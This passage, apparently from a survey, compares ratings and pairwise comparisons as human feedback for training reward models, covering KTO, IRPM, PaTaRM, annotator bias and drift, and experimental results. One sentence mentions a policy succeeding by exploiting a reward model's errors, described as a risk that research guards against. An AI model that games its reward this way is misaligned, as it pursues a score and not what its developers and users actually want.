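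Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model on such labels without a separate reward model. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each response has the same score as in DPO, here called h. The reference point z is β times an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the starting model overall. Leaving aside the weights that balance the two kinds of label, the loss is

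1 − σ(h − z) for a good response, and 1 − σ(z − h) for a bad one.

If h is 2 and z is 0.5, a thumbs up gives a loss of 0.18 and a thumbs down gives 0.82. The loss cannot exceed 1, and its gradient shrinks when the score is far from the reference point in either direction. This limits the damage from mislabelled responses, but the policy may also fail to learn from correct labels that are very hard to fit.

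Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. They made most of their labels by splitting up comparisons, marking each preferred response as good and each rejected one as bad. In one test they discarded 90% of the good examples, and KTO still did better than DPO.

### What a rating adds

A person can rate an option without seeing another one. A five-point rating of one clip carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, while a comparison requires watching two clips and carries at most one bit. In practice a rating carries less than its maximum, because people use some grades far more than others and make mistakes when giving numbers.

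A rating can also show whether an option is good enough. If a robot drops the cup in two runs, a comparison of them still produces a winner, and White and colleagues point out that the annotator cannot record that both were bad. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, since two perfect runs would also tie. With ratings, a developer can discard every response below a chosen grade, or check whether the policy is close to what people want. Wu, White and colleagues also use low grades to steer the policy directly, by adding a training term that pushes it away from the behaviour in poorly rated clips, most strongly for the lowest class. With five classes, this raised the score on Half-Cheetah from 205 to 297.

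Finally, ratings can rank options that nobody has compared directly. If the best cup run gets five stars and the best toast run gets three, the cup run ranks higher, which comparisons within each task can't show. This works only if a star means the same thing in both tasks. If an annotator grades each run relative to what is typical for its task, the ratings can't be compared across tasks. Scales can also differ between annotators. Kharyal and colleagues warn users of their dataset against comparing raw ratings from different annotators, because each person chose a different scale.

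Ratings don't distinguish between options with the same grade. If runs A and B are both rated "good", only a comparison shows that B is better. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons.

### Absolute scores from comparison data

Several teams in 2026 used only comparisons to train reward models that score one response at a time, partly to reduce the number of verdicts needed. Many recent reward models are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, and the most widely used kind reads two responses and picks one. Judging every pair among 16 responses takes 120 verdicts, while scoring each response separately takes 16. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives this difference as a reason for training policies with separate scores. Reward models that score single responses could also be trained on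 human scores, but Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, consider those more expensive to collect at scale than comparisons.

In IRPM, the reward model reads one response at a time and writes a critique and a score. For each human comparison, it does this several times for the preferred response and several times for the rejected one. In one version of the method, the reward for a preferred response's score is the fraction of the rejected response's scores that it exceeds, and the reward for a rejected response's score is the fraction of the preferred response's scores that it falls below. If the preferred response gets 9, 8 and 6 and the rejected one gets 7, 5 and 4, the 9 and the 8 each earn a reward of 1, and the 6 earns 0.67 because it exceeds only two of the three rejected scores. Reinforcement learning then makes the critiques that led to the 9 and the 8 more likely and the one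 that led to the 6 less likely. Song and colleagues trained on about 21,000 comparisons with clear preferences. Their models beat earlier critique-writing models that score single responses by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks, and came close to the best models that read both responses together.

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2026) compare each score with the average score for the other response, and have the model write extra grading criteria for each prompt. A score on the correct side of that average receives a larger reward if it differs from the average by more than 2 points. When every correct score received the same reward, training of the smaller model collapsed.

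They also trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the same data. The 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model had an accuracy of 86.3% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for PaTaRM. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, PaTaRM was more accurate, with 78.7% against 70.3%. When the models chose among eight answers from a small language model, PaTaRM's choices beat a reference model's answers 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley–Terry model's choices.

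A model can still be more accurate when it reads both options together. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which concerns generated driving scenes, a model that saw two images at once predicted 95% of test preferences, and one that scored them separately predicted 91%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about chatbots that play characters, uses separate scores for training and both kinds of model for evaluation, which makes it harder for a policy to succeed by exploiting the errors of one kind.

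Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the zero point of that prompt's scores, so they can't by themselves make scores comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) nevertheless calls scores from a Bradley–Terry model "absolute" and recommends them for setting thresholds. The newer methods, IRPM and PaTaRM, have the same limitation, because adding 1 to every score for a prompt would leave all their rewards unchanged. If a 7 means the same on two prompts, that must come from the grading instructions, any earlier training on scores and the language model's existing tendencies.

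In one test, Jian and colleagues flipped half the preference labels at random, which left no information in them. The Bradley–Terry model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then partly recovered. They attribute the recovery in part to what PaTaRM had learned in an earlier stage of training.

The zero point may not matter for policy training. Xu, Gao and colleagues train their image model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the zero point, and the division removes the common unit across prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum showed that comparisons also lack. This happens even if the reward model was trained on perfect human ratings.

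## Why absolute numbers are hard to give

Perfect human ratings are hard to get because a rating takes more knowledge than a comparison. To rate cup run A 7 out of 10, an annotator has to settle on a zero point, a unit, the range of possible performance and a way to add up good and bad moments. The annotator can see that run B, which spilled nothing, was better than run A, and that run C, which dropped the cup, was the worst, without settling any of these.

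Run C's score depends on what zero means. If zero is a run that leaves the cup where it was, run C belongs below zero, but if zero is the worst thing the robot could do, such as emptying the cup over a laptop, run C might get a 3. It ranks last either way. The size of a point is also undefined. One annotator takes off one point for a small spill and another takes off three, but both rank B above A.

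An annotator who watches run A first doesn't know how well the robot can carry a cup. Run A, which has a small spill, may deserve a 9 if the robot can't do better, or a 5 if most runs spill nothing. Whether run B is better than run A doesn't depend on the robot's other runs.

To give a run a single number, an annotator also has to combine its good and bad moments. Run A contains several seconds of quick, steady movement and one second of spilling. The annotator could average over the moments, subtract a penalty for the spill or judge the run by its worst moment, and these methods could give three different numbers. Dropping the cup is worse by any of them, so the comparison is easy. It is even easier when two runs match until the last step, because the annotator only has to compare that step.

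People find absolute judgments difficult even for a single physical quality. In experiments from the 1950s, listeners who heard one tone at a time could sort pitches into only about six classes without error, and spreading the tones over a wider range barely helped. The same people can tell far more pitches apart when they hear two tones in a row.

### Different people, different scales

Suppose one annotator would give run A a 6 and run B an 8, while a stricter one would give A a 3 and B a 5. Both prefer B by two points. If the lenient annotator scores only A and the strict one scores only B, A wins 6 to 5, because the three-point difference in strictness outweighs the two-point difference in quality. If they swap runs, B wins 8 to 3. When the runs are assigned at random, the higher score therefore identifies the better run only half the time. In a comparison, the same person judges both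 runs, so strictness cancels out.

Real annotators differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in how strict they are. When participants in *IKIWISI* (2025) rated visual patterns, some were generous, some kept to a narrow part of the scale and others used more of it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people rate chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. They chose scores to capture strength of preference, and accepted that these would be harder to compare between people than orderings would be. If one person gives a reply 40 and another gives it 80, we can't tell from those two scores whether they disagree about the reply or only use the scale differently.

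A single annotator can also score inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator's scores for the same model's identical replies to the same prompt differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the cases show how large such inconsistencies can get but not how common they are.

### Drift

An annotator's standards may change as the work goes on. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. After the first wave, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to match the human ratings and used it to select new AI-written ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but a human-written idea that appeared unchanged in both waves rose by 0.44 points. Relative to this control, the AI's ideas fell by 0.15 points. Without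 the control, the researchers would have reported an improvement, though a single repeated idea gives only a rough measure of drift.

Large changes within a session seem to be rarer, at least where questions have right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) split 200 image labels from each of 2,571 people into an earlier and a later half. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for only 18 people. This is a better measure of lapses in attention than of shifting standards, because naming the object in a picture doesn't require a personal scale.

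Annotators' comparisons can also change over time, for example if they start to care more about brevity. For this reason OpenAI, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches and tracked how often annotators preferred each source. But an annotator who becomes more lenient without changing criteria will give higher ratings and still make the same comparisons.

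### What came just before

*Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (Mozer, Pashler and colleagues, 2010) argues that people can't use an absolute scale at all and rely instead on reference points from recent experience. The most recent reference point is the previous option.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured how the preceding sentence influences ratings of machine translations. Workers scored batches of 100 sentences on a 100-point slider, with at least 15 workers per batch. Sentences that followed a low-scoring one were rated 0.18 of a worker's standard deviation lower than sentences that followed a high-scoring one. Averaging over 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because everyone had seen the sentences in the same order.

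For reliable workers, the pull towards the previous score was about three times as strong in the first third of a batch as in the last third, perhaps because they were still settling on a scale early on. The pull was much stronger for workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, and it did not fade.

The effect can also run the other way. In two yes-or-no tasks that Mathur and colleagues examined, workers tended to switch answers from one question to the next. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed less subjective and got lower scores. A developer who doesn't know which way the effect runs can't subtract it. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns a shared bias into noise that averages out over workers. The noise can't average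 out when each option gets only one rating, as in much reward learning.

### The range of options shown

A rating depends on the whole set of options as well as the last one. In a typical experiment, people lift weights and rate each one from 1, "very light", to 7, "very heavy". When the experimenter changes the other weights in the set, people rate the same weight differently. Psychologists have found the same pattern in ratings of the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of faces.

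Range–frequency theory explains these ratings as a compromise between two quantities. The range part is the option's position between the worst option shown (0) and the best (1). The frequency part is the share of the other options that it beats. The table applies the theory to run A, weighting the two parts equally and using the usual values of 2 for B, 1 for A and −1 for C.

| Runs shown | Range part | Frequency part | Rating of A, from 1 to 7 |
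|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| A, B, C and a disaster worth −4 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| A, B, C and seven more dropped cups | 0.67 | 0.89 | 5.7 |

A real annotator remembers other spills and wouldn't give run A the lowest grade just because run B was the only alternative. But ratings still shift in that direction, which is a problem for reward learning. Run A gets a high rating early in training, when the robot drops most cups, and a lower one later, when most runs are good.

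At the start of a session, the annotator doesn't know the range of the items. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) studied this in an experiment. Paid workers saw items one at a time and had to place each in the top 10% of the whole set, the next 10% and so on, without changing earlier answers. They earned more for accuracy, but they had no way to know where the first item belonged.

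### Crowding at the top

Suppose an annotator has given run B a 10, and the robot then carries the cup just as cleanly in half the time. The new run also gets a 10, because the scale has no higher number. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out that this limit does the most harm when the order of the very best options matters, as in a recommendation system that shows people only the top 1%.

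Kirk and colleagues found that scores bunched towards 100 when people rated particular qualities of a chatbot's replies, such as how well written they were. This was partly expected, since each person was rating the model they had already scored highest. Similarly, as a policy improves during training, more of its output gets the top grade, and the ratings contain less and less information about what to improve next.

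### Praise for improvement

People who train a program while watching it often judge its actions against what it usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Online workers had to teach it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them beforehand that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

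After every step, the worker moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. Zero meant doing nothing. Each dog made three runs. In the first two it behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the detour. The researchers looked at the scores for the first step of the third run, which was the same in all three groups.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean score for the same step | Median |
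|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The group with bad dogs differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Workers punished the alright dog, perhaps because it wasn't getting better. If they had been measuring only change, they would have scored it near zero, since it was doing the same as before.

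MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage function of reinforcement learning:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following that policy from state s. Suppose an action leads to cup run A, worth 1. While the policy always drops the cup, which is worth −1, the action's advantage is 1 − (−1) = 2. Once the policy always produces run A, the advantage is 0, and once it always produces run B, worth 2, the advantage is 1 − 2 = −1. A reward model that fits all three numbers as ratings of the same action will learn a value between −1 and 2 that depends on how often people gave feedback at each stage.

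TAMER treats live feedback in this way, and MacGlashan and colleagues built a case where it unlearned a correct action. They taught a wheeled robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rapid rewards, which added up to a large number. Later, the robot stayed still in a similar situation and got a single small reward. This lowered the predicted rating for staying still, and the robot drove off.

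The COACH method treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any positive signal makes the action more likely. With COACH, a robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. However, feedback given on an old policy can be wrong for a new one. A comparison doesn't go out of date in this way because its baseline is the other option.

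### Putting the scales in line

The simplest correction is to subtract each annotator's average score from their ratings. In the calibration example, the lenient annotator's average is 7 and the strict one's is 4, so both end up with −1 for A and 1 for B. Dividing the results by each annotator's standard deviation also corrects for differences in how much of the scale they use.

Normalising works only if each annotator rates several options and the sets are similar in overall quality. If the lenient annotator rates only A and the strict one only B, both scores become zero and the ratings' information is lost. If one annotator rates A and a better option B, while another rates A and a worse option C, A scores below average with the first and above average with the second. John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, found normalising "significantly harmful"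 in peer review, where each reviewer reads only a few papers.

A statistical model can estimate strictness and quality together. Many-facet Rasch models, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits to human and machine ratings of summaries, extend the idea of cut-points between grades:

log(P(grade k + 1) / P(grade k)) = θ − ρ − δ − τk.

The option's quality is θ, the annotator's severity is ρ, the difficulty of scoring well on a criterion is δ, and the threshold between two neighbouring grades is τk. If θ = 1 and both δ and τk are zero, a lenient annotator with ρ = −1 chooses the higher of the two grades at odds of 7.4 to 1, and a strict one with ρ = 1 does so at even odds. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds that if the estimated thresholds come out in the wrong order, annotators are probably not using the grades as intended.

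Severity moves all of an annotator's thresholds by the same amount, so this model can't describe someone who avoids both ends of the scale. A model that learns each annotator's thresholds separately can, but it needs more ratings from each person. In either model, any two annotators must have rated some of the same options, or be linked by a chain of annotators in which each shares options with the next. Otherwise, we can't tell from the data whether an annotator is strict or saw worse options.

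Developers can also try to prevent the problem by anchoring the scale with an example run for each grade, or with written criteria such as "6: delivers the cup but spills a little". Examples supply the zero and the unit, and criteria turn part of the judgment into a check of facts. Labels alone aren't enough, since scores depended on context both on the dog trainers' slider, which had labelled points, and on the translation slider, which had marks dividing it into quarters. Labels may still have reduced the effect, because neither experiment included a version without them.

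Another remedy keeps only the parts of the ratings likely to be consistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used live feedback from 50 people who had each watched programs learn three games. Similar behaviour often got very different scores from the same person. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, though random noise would look much the same in their plots. They assume that a person's standards hold steady for about five seconds, so they compare every pair of the ten scores within each five-second window, which gives 45 comparisons. Scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as ties. They then train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on these comparisons.

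Fageot and colleagues instead treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary option whose score the model learns from the data. This option is the neutral point of the rating scale, and it lets ratings and ordinary comparisons train the same scores. Because all ratings share one neutral point, the basic model doesn't correct for strict and lenient annotators.

### Ratings with arbitrary scales

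Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that keeping only the order of each person's scores discards usable information, even when nothing is known about how annotators use the scale.

In their simplest case there are two options and two annotators, and each annotator scores one option. No one has seen both, so order alone allows only a guess, which is right half the time. Wang and Shah's rule picks the option with the higher score, but not always. If the scores differ by g, it does so with probability

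(1 + g/(1 + g)) / 2,

and otherwise picks the other option. In the calibration example, the two possible assignments give scores of 6 for A against 5 for B, or 3 for A against 8 for B. In the first case g is 1, so the rule wrongly picks A 75% of the time and correctly picks B 25% of the time. In the second, g is 5 and the rule correctly picks B 92% of the time. Since the assignments are equally likely, it is right 58% of the time overall.

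The rule works because a correct lead tends to be larger than a misleading one. The lenient annotator's leniency adds to the difference in quality when they score the better run and offsets it when they score the worse one. Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats guessing for any two scales, even if an adversary chooses them. No deterministic rule can do this. With more annotators, there are still sets of scales for which choosing the option with the higher mean or median score does not beat guessing, however many people take part, because each new person may bring a new distortion. A majority vote over many uses of the random rule does beat guessing for every set of scales.

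The result also extends to longer rankings in which each annotator scores a random pair of options. The method starts with an order that agrees with everyone's judgments, then uses the scores to decide whether to swap neighbouring options whose order the judgments don't determine. If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, this method recovers the exact ranking more often than any method that uses order alone.

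The theorem assumes that each annotator always gives a higher score to an option with a higher true value, and that options are assigned to annotators at random. The main proof also assumes scores without random error, though Wang and Shah extend it to noisy scores. Drift and context effects break the first assumption, because the same person then uses different scales at different times. Crowding at the top of the scale can break it too. If both annotators would give both options a 10, the rule does no better than chance.

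The advantage can also be tiny. If the lenient annotator's scores were 100 points higher, the rule would be right 50.01% of the time. When annotators agree on the scale, the rule does worse than picking the higher score. If both would give A a 6 and B an 8, picking the higher score would always be right, while the random rule would be right 83% of the time. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both annotators were accurate, and 9% fewer when one added a constant to every score.

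The rule recovers only an order, so a learner still doesn't get the sizes of the differences. Wang and Shah had peer review and careful laboratory tests in mind, and they exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings and ranking is often faster. Christiano and colleagues' contractors did that kind of work, judging clips in 3 to 5 seconds each.

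## Comparisons and ratings tested side by side

Anyone with ratings for cup runs A and B can put the runs in order, but the order isn't enough to recover the ratings. By the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, no calculation on a set of data can add information about what produced it. So an estimate based only on the order of the ratings can't beat the best estimate based on the ratings themselves. Ratings may therefore seem to contain at least as much information as comparisons.

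Shah, Parekh and colleagues point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) that this argument is flawed because it assumes people who compare two options directly give the same answers we would get by ordering their ratings. Suppose each rating equals a run's true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two ratings includes both errors, so its standard deviation is √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8, and run B (worth 2) outscores run A (worth 1) only 64% of the time. If the noise in a direct comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the same person picks B 84% of the time. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because direct comparisons are new data rather than a processed form of the ratings.

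Only an experiment with people can show whether direct comparisons are less noisy than scores. Christiano and colleagues tested the two against each other, but their test couldn't show this because a program supplied the scores without error.

### Seven tasks, asked both ways

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 people for each task and randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to look at the items in pairs and judge which had the higher number.

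The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by ordering each person's answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had right answers. For the two that had none, advertising taglines and search results, "error" means how often people's answers disagreed. Later versions of the work, including Shah et al.'s 2016 journal article, give different figures from the 2014 paper. Each cell below lists comparisons first and ratings second.

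| Task | Errors, 2014 | Errors, revised | Median time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6%, 18% | 6%, 17% | 98 s, 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13%, 17% | 13%, 17% | 31 s, 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17%, 46% | 17%, 20% | 84 s, 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40%, 46% | 40%, 42% | 316 s, 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20%, 31% | 20%, 29% | 66 s, 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29%, 31% | 44%, 42% | 251 s, 342 s |
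| Relevance of search results | 22%, 27% | 31%, 35% | 105 s, 185 s |

The most striking gap in the original table, for city distances, almost disappeared in the revision, and the result for taglines reversed. Comparisons still had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons derived from ratings differed by more than chance. They used every task except the circles, with 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived from ratings. For each pair of items, they measured how often one beat the other in each set, then combined the differences between the sets into a single number. When they repeatedly shuffled the answers between the two sets, 0.3% of the shuffles produced a number at least as large (p = 0.003). The same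 test found no significant difference between two consecutive seasons of European football results (p = 0.971).

The test treats all answers as independent, though each person gave several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The test also doesn't show which form is more accurate. With roughly 300 answers of each kind per task, the gaps for piano notes and circles are too large to be explained by chance, but any one of the other gaps could be.

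People finished the comparison version sooner in every task, but it asked for about half as many answers because each answer covered two items. They took 31 seconds to compare ten photographs in five pairs and 70 seconds to estimate ten ages, or about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per estimate. Comparing two taglines took about 50% longer than rating one. Comparisons therefore saved time per item viewed, but little or none per answer.

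Experts also seem to agree more when they compare than when they rate. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways, and they agreed more when comparing on nearly every combination of painting type and criterion. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparisons help most where the criteria are vague. However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, found that comparisons amplify subtle and often unimportant differences, such as tone. If every judge prefers the more confident of two answers, they will agree even when that answer is wrong.

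### How accurate comparisons have to be

Even if comparisons are less noisy, ratings may be the better choice, because each one can carry more bits. Shah and colleagues worked out how the two effects balance. Suppose people give n judgments of d options, spread evenly. With ratings, each option gets n/d of them. If the noise in a single rating has standard deviation σc, averaging n/d ratings leaves an expected squared error of

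error per option = d × σc² / n.

With 10 options, 200 ratings and a σc of 2, the error is 10 × 4 / 200 = 0.2.

For comparisons, they assumed Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation σo in the difference between two impressions and true scores between −B and B. They proved that the best method's error, on the hardest set of scores, lies between two bounds:

0.0008κ × d × σo² / n ≤ error per option ≤ (5/κ²) × d × σo² / n,

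where κ = Φ(2B/σo) × (1 − Φ(2B/σo)). This is the probability of a right choice times the probability of a wrong one for the widest possible gap. If people almost never get the widest pair wrong, κ is tiny and the upper bound is huge, because choices that are nearly unanimous reveal little about the size of a gap.

Both errors are proportional to d/n, so once there are enough judgments for the theorem to apply, the choice between ratings and comparisons depends only on the noise in each form and the range of the scores, not on the number of options or judgments. Shah and colleagues advise asking a few questions in each form about items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough. In reward learning the true values are usually unknown, so a developer would have to estimate the noise from how often annotators contradict each other.

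The theorem's bounds are too loose to determine what counts as "low enough". If B and σo are both 1, κ is 0.022, and ratings must be about 100 times as noisy as comparisons before the bounds guarantee that comparisons are better. Comparisons must be about 240 times as noisy as ratings before the bounds guarantee that ratings are better. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in the later version that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants.

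A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful threshold for options that are close in quality. For these, one comparison gives as much information as a numerical measurement of the gap with variance πσo²/2. Spreading such measurements evenly over all pairs gives an error per option of about (π/4) × d × σo² / n, so comparisons are better if σo is below about 1.13σc. If people compared two options by silently rating both and subtracting, σo would be √2 × σc, or 1.41σc, and ratings would be better, as the data-processing argument predicts. Direct comparison therefore has to remove at least a fifth of that noise to do better than rating, and more when the options are far apart.

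Shah and colleagues also tested the two forms on real answers to three of the tasks. In each of 100 trials, they drew five people at random from each version, estimated the scores from those people's answers and compared the estimates with the truth. The rank correlation in the table is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
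|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons recovered the order better than ratings in all three tasks. They recovered the values much better only for city distances, and that row is doubtful. The row is the same in the 2014 paper and the revised one, although the error rate for distance ratings fell from 46% to 20% between the two versions. An error rate of 46% corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.08, and one of 20% to about 0.6. The 0.085 in that row is close to the first of these, so it probably comes from the uncorrected data.

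### Two verdicts on the same chatbot answers

The quality of a chatbot's response is a matter of judgment, unlike a distance or an age, which has a right answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Thirteen people rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared pairs and could answer "equal". For each pair, the researchers combined three people's answers in each format, then checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison. GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs both ways.

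| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings equal, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Comparison equal, ratings have a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed in 59.4% of the cases judged by people. The paper's introduction gives 58%, but that is the figure for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the newest model tested, the two disagreed in 50% of cases, plus or minus 4 percentage points.

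Ties cause about three-quarters of the disagreement between human ratings and comparisons. When the ratings are equal but the comparison has a winner, the two may not conflict, since a seven-point scale can't capture small differences. Ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners in only one case in seven.

People also disagree with each other when they answer the same question in the same form. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). So changing the form of the question changed the verdict about as often as changing the annotator did.

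This doesn't prove that the form has no effect. Combining three people's answers should reduce noise, so two combined verdicts should agree more often than one person agrees with a majority. But the judgments were so noisy that any effect is hard to isolate. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of ties and wins would agree 56% of the time by this measure.

Another of the researchers' tests supports the same conclusion. When annotators rated both responses in a pair side by side, the order of their ratings differed from the order of the separate ratings in 58% of 500 cases, although both sets of ratings used the same scale. Either the ratings were very noisy or seeing the other response changed them.

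### Does each form favour its own models?

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on 24,600 of GPT-3.5's ratings and another on 46,500 of its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked the best. People judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The table gives the increase in win rate, in percentage points, over a response that Alpaca produced without selection.

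| Reward model trained on | When people compared the responses | When people rated the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The researchers conclude that each form of evaluation favours the model trained on the same form of feedback. They suggest that people attend to different qualities depending on whether they are comparing responses or rating them. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. A reward model trained on comparisons would learn to favour dense answers, and evaluators who compare responses would like those answers too.

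The evidence for this is one-sided. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point lead for ratings in the last column is within sampling error. The 5.9-point lead for comparisons in the other column is more convincing, though that reward model was also trained on nearly twice as many judgments. The scoring of ties may explain part of the contrast. A tie counts as half a win, and ratings produced more ties in the earlier data, which would pull every win rate towards 50% and shrink the differences between models.

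The different loss functions don't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared when the researchers converted the ratings to comparisons before training. A developer who evaluates a model only by comparisons may therefore overestimate how much training on comparisons has improved it.

### Reward models trained on matched data

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same annotators both rate and compare the same responses. Three to five people judged each pair. They first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

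Ratings and comparisons matched far more closely than in Bansal and colleagues' data, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Some of this agreement must come from the procedure, since someone who has just rated one response higher is unlikely to prefer the other. Even so, annotators shared a preference in 45.5% of the cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

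The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no overall preference, which left 7,118. They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The margin loss from Llama 2 and the weighted loss from HelpSteer2 are the two ways of using grades.

| Judgments used | Loss | Accuracy |
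|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0% |
| Comparisons without grades | Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Graded comparisons | Margin | 91.5% |
| Graded comparisons | Weighted | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons without grades | Squared error, then Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then graded comparisons | Squared error, then margin | 93.0% |
| Ratings, then graded comparisons | Squared error, then weighted | 93.7% |

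Ratings and graded comparisons did about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of each preference. They got the best result by training a model on ratings first and then on graded comparisons. They also extrapolated the change in the model's weights from the second stage, which raised accuracy to 94.1% and put the model first among more than 140 on the benchmark's leaderboard in October 2024.

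Combining the two forms gained only 0.7 points over ratings alone, which could be chance on a test of this size. The combined model also went through two stages of training instead of one. Still, the two forms could plausibly complement each other, since annotators often preferred one of two equally rated responses.

In early trials, Wang and colleagues also tried to get comparisons without extra annotation by subtracting one response's rating from another's. Bradley–Terry models trained on these derived preferences did relatively poorly. The researchers suspect that people who rate responses one at a time apply different expectations from people who rank them.

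RewardBench tests only whether a model puts two responses in the right order, so accurate absolute scores don't improve a model's result, though they are useful elsewhere. The ratings model's scores mostly stayed within its training range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, while the final combined model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7. The researchers recommend ratings models for filtering data and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning.

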